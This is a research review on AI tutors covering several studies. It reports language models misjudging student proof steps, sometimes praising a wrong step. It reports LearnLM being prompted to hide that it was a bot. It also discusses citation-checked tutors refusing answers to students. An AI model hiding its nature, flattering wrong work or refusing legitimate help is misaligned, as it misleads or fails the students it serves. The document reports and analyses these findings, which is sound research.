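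The researchers took 516 partly finished proofs from the logs of an undergraduate course. For each of the 32 underlying problems, they built a knowledge graph. Unlike in a course graph, each node is a stage of the proof, and each link is a permitted step to another stage. Because there are only 15 rules, a program can list every valid step and classify a proposed step as optimal, valid but roundabout, or wrong.

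Seven language models first acted as students and proposed a next step for every proof. Each model then gave feedback on its own steps in three roles. As a peer, it received only the correct next step. As a teacher, it also received the rule and the statements that led to that step. As a judge, it received the teacher's information and the peer's feedback. This produced 10,836 pairs of steps and feedback.

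All seven models recognised optimal steps almost perfectly, with F1 scores of at least 94%. They did much worse on the other two categories:

| Model | Valid but roundabout steps called wrong | Wrong steps called valid |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 91% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 | 55% | 28% |
| GPT-o3 | 41% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |

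Giving the models more of the solution made almost no difference. An AI tutor can therefore have the right answer in its prompt and still misjudge a student who used a different method.

One example shows why a citation would not help. The simulated student started from $\neg(\neg G \land B)$, which means "it is not the case that G is false and B is true". The student removed what looked like a double negation and got $G \land B$, "G and B are both true". This is wrong, because the first statement also holds when G is true and B is false. The peer still wrote "Great job applying double negation here!" A course graph would probably have a node for the double negation rule that the tutor could cite, but the node would not show whether the student had used the rule correctly.

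The error rates may not carry over to real students. Each model judged steps it had proposed itself, and a model that misunderstands a rule will probably approve its own mistakes in applying it. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Yasir and colleagues suggest using the knowledge graph to diagnose the student's step and the language model to conduct the conversation, though they haven't built this. In logic, a program could look up the step and tell the model whether it is valid. It could do much the same for a present-value calculation by recomputing each line. An essay on monetary policy, however, has no list of valid next steps to check against.

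Asking another model to review the feedback is less reliable. A companion study, *When Verification Hurts* (Yasir, Tithi and colleagues, 2026), measured how often simulated students got the next step right after receiving feedback. A reviewing model improved results when the original feedback was less than 70% accurate. When the feedback was more than 85% accurate, the review lowered performance by 4 to 6 percentage points because it made the feedback too specific.

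### Human approval in the LearnLM trial

A human tutor can judge a student's reasoning, the tone of a reply and its facts together. Google and Eedi, an online mathematics platform, tested human review of AI tutor messages in five UK secondary schools and reported the results in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Google's LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, drafted chat messages, and a qualified teacher approved, edited or replaced each one before the student saw it.

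The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a pre-written hint whenever they got the first question of a unit wrong. The other 74 got a chat session, and the platform randomly chose between a human tutor alone and LearnLM under supervision. LearnLM's prompt contained the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, but the messages had no citations.

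The 17 tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji. They edited or replaced 926 drafts. They changed 44.3% of these mainly because of pace, typically because the student had found the answer and wanted to move on. They changed another 33.6% to make facts or context clearer and 19.5% to adjust the tone. A citation checker would not have caught problems of pace or tone.

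A later review found five factual errors, which the paper reports as 0.1% of all drafts. But the tutors reviewed only the drafts they had changed, so the review would have missed any mistake in a message that a tutor approved without changes. The five errors are 0.5% of the changed drafts, and the error rate among approved messages is unknown. A second tutor could estimate that rate by checking a random sample of the approved messages.

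In one of the five drafts with errors, LearnLM asked a student to explain why the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor changed the number to 3. In another, it praised the student and asked about "those three numbers" when there were two. In two others, it misstated the answer option or value the student had chosen. The fifth contained a stray Chinese word. All five drafts combined questions with praise or remarks about the student's answer, so a checker that exempted such text from citation would probably have let them through. A program could have caught the two misstated choices by comparing them with the platform's record of the student's answer.

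The paper estimates these success rates, adjusted for students' earlier performance:

| Support after a mistake | Same question right on second try | Any later question in the unit right | First question of next unit right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with supervision | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

Supervised LearnLM did about as well as human tutors on the current unit. On the next unit, it led by 5.5 percentage points, but this lead is less certain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better.

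The trial had no group that used LearnLM without supervision, so it can't show how much the supervision contributed. It also provides little evidence about how students treat answers they know come from a machine, because the chat looked the same in both kinds of session and LearnLM was instructed in its prompt not to reveal that it was a bot. Students had, however, agreed to take part knowing that their tutors might use AI.

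Human approval also takes a lot of a teacher's time if the teacher has to read every message. Fourteen of the 17 tutors named support for several students at once as LearnLM's most useful feature, but the trial did not measure how many students a tutor could handle. A school could reduce the work by sending a teacher only the drafts that fail an automatic check. The teacher could approve correct answers that the program would otherwise have refused, but would not see wrong answers that passed the check.

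### What a refusal may do to a student

The evidence on refusals is indirect. LearnLM's supervisors reported that students became frustrated when the model kept asking questions instead of letting them move on, and one said some students "lost complete interest in the question". A refusal may have a similar effect, particularly if the student knows the topic was covered in last week's lecture.

Shapiro and Lindemann replayed 400 scripted conversation turns across five courses, and CourseChat found no suitable passage for 93 of them. Twelve were intentional refusals because the instructor had restricted the tutor to one module, and fifteen were follow-ups to quiz questions. The other 66 concerned 24 topics, and the developers found material on 19 of those topics when they searched again with cleaner wording.

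A student who gets no answer can also ask a different chatbot. Lethbridge already gives its students Copilot and Gemini, and many use ChatGPT. A strict tutor may therefore lead some students to use a tool with no checker and no access to the course's definitions. A school will miss this effect if it counts only the wrong answers its own tutor gives.

Getting an answer does not always help students learn. Shapiro and Lindemann summarise an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Students with a relatively unrestricted AI assistant did better than students without AI during practice, but worse on a later exam taken unaided. A version with teaching safeguards reduced this harm. A refusal might likewise push a student to attempt the problem alone, but a citation checker refuses when a source is missing, whether or not the student would benefit from more effort.

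When an answer fails the citation check, the tutor can offer something else, such as a pre-written hint. Eedi showed one immediately when a student cancelled a chat session. In the trial, students who received hints got 65.4% of second attempts right, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing among the remaining options. Students in chat sessions did better, but hints need no live check because a teacher can approve them in advance. Every student in the trial got some help after a mistake, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the hint and how much from trying again.

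### Learning with and without a checker

None of the citation-checker papers discussed so far compares how much students learn with and without a checker. Shapiro and Lindemann say that their study does not establish learning gains. The LearnLM trial measured learning, but a person decided which answers reached students.

A direct test would randomly assign students to the same tutor with the checker on or off. Each student should keep the same version throughout, because using the checker in one session may make a student trust the tutor more in the next. The test should compare how well the two groups later solve new problems without help, as Shapiro and Lindemann recommend for their own tutor. It should also record how often students open sources, ask again after a refusal, or give up.

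The test would have to be large. LearnLM's result for the next unit rests on about 700 observations from the two kinds of chat session, too few to rule out a difference of zero. A checker that changes only a small share of answers would probably have a smaller effect. Detecting a difference of two percentage points would take roughly 9,000 observations in each group, even if every observation came from a different student. A school could more easily measure intermediate steps, for example by planting a few wrong answers with valid citations in a supervised exercise and counting how many students notice before the teacher corrects them.
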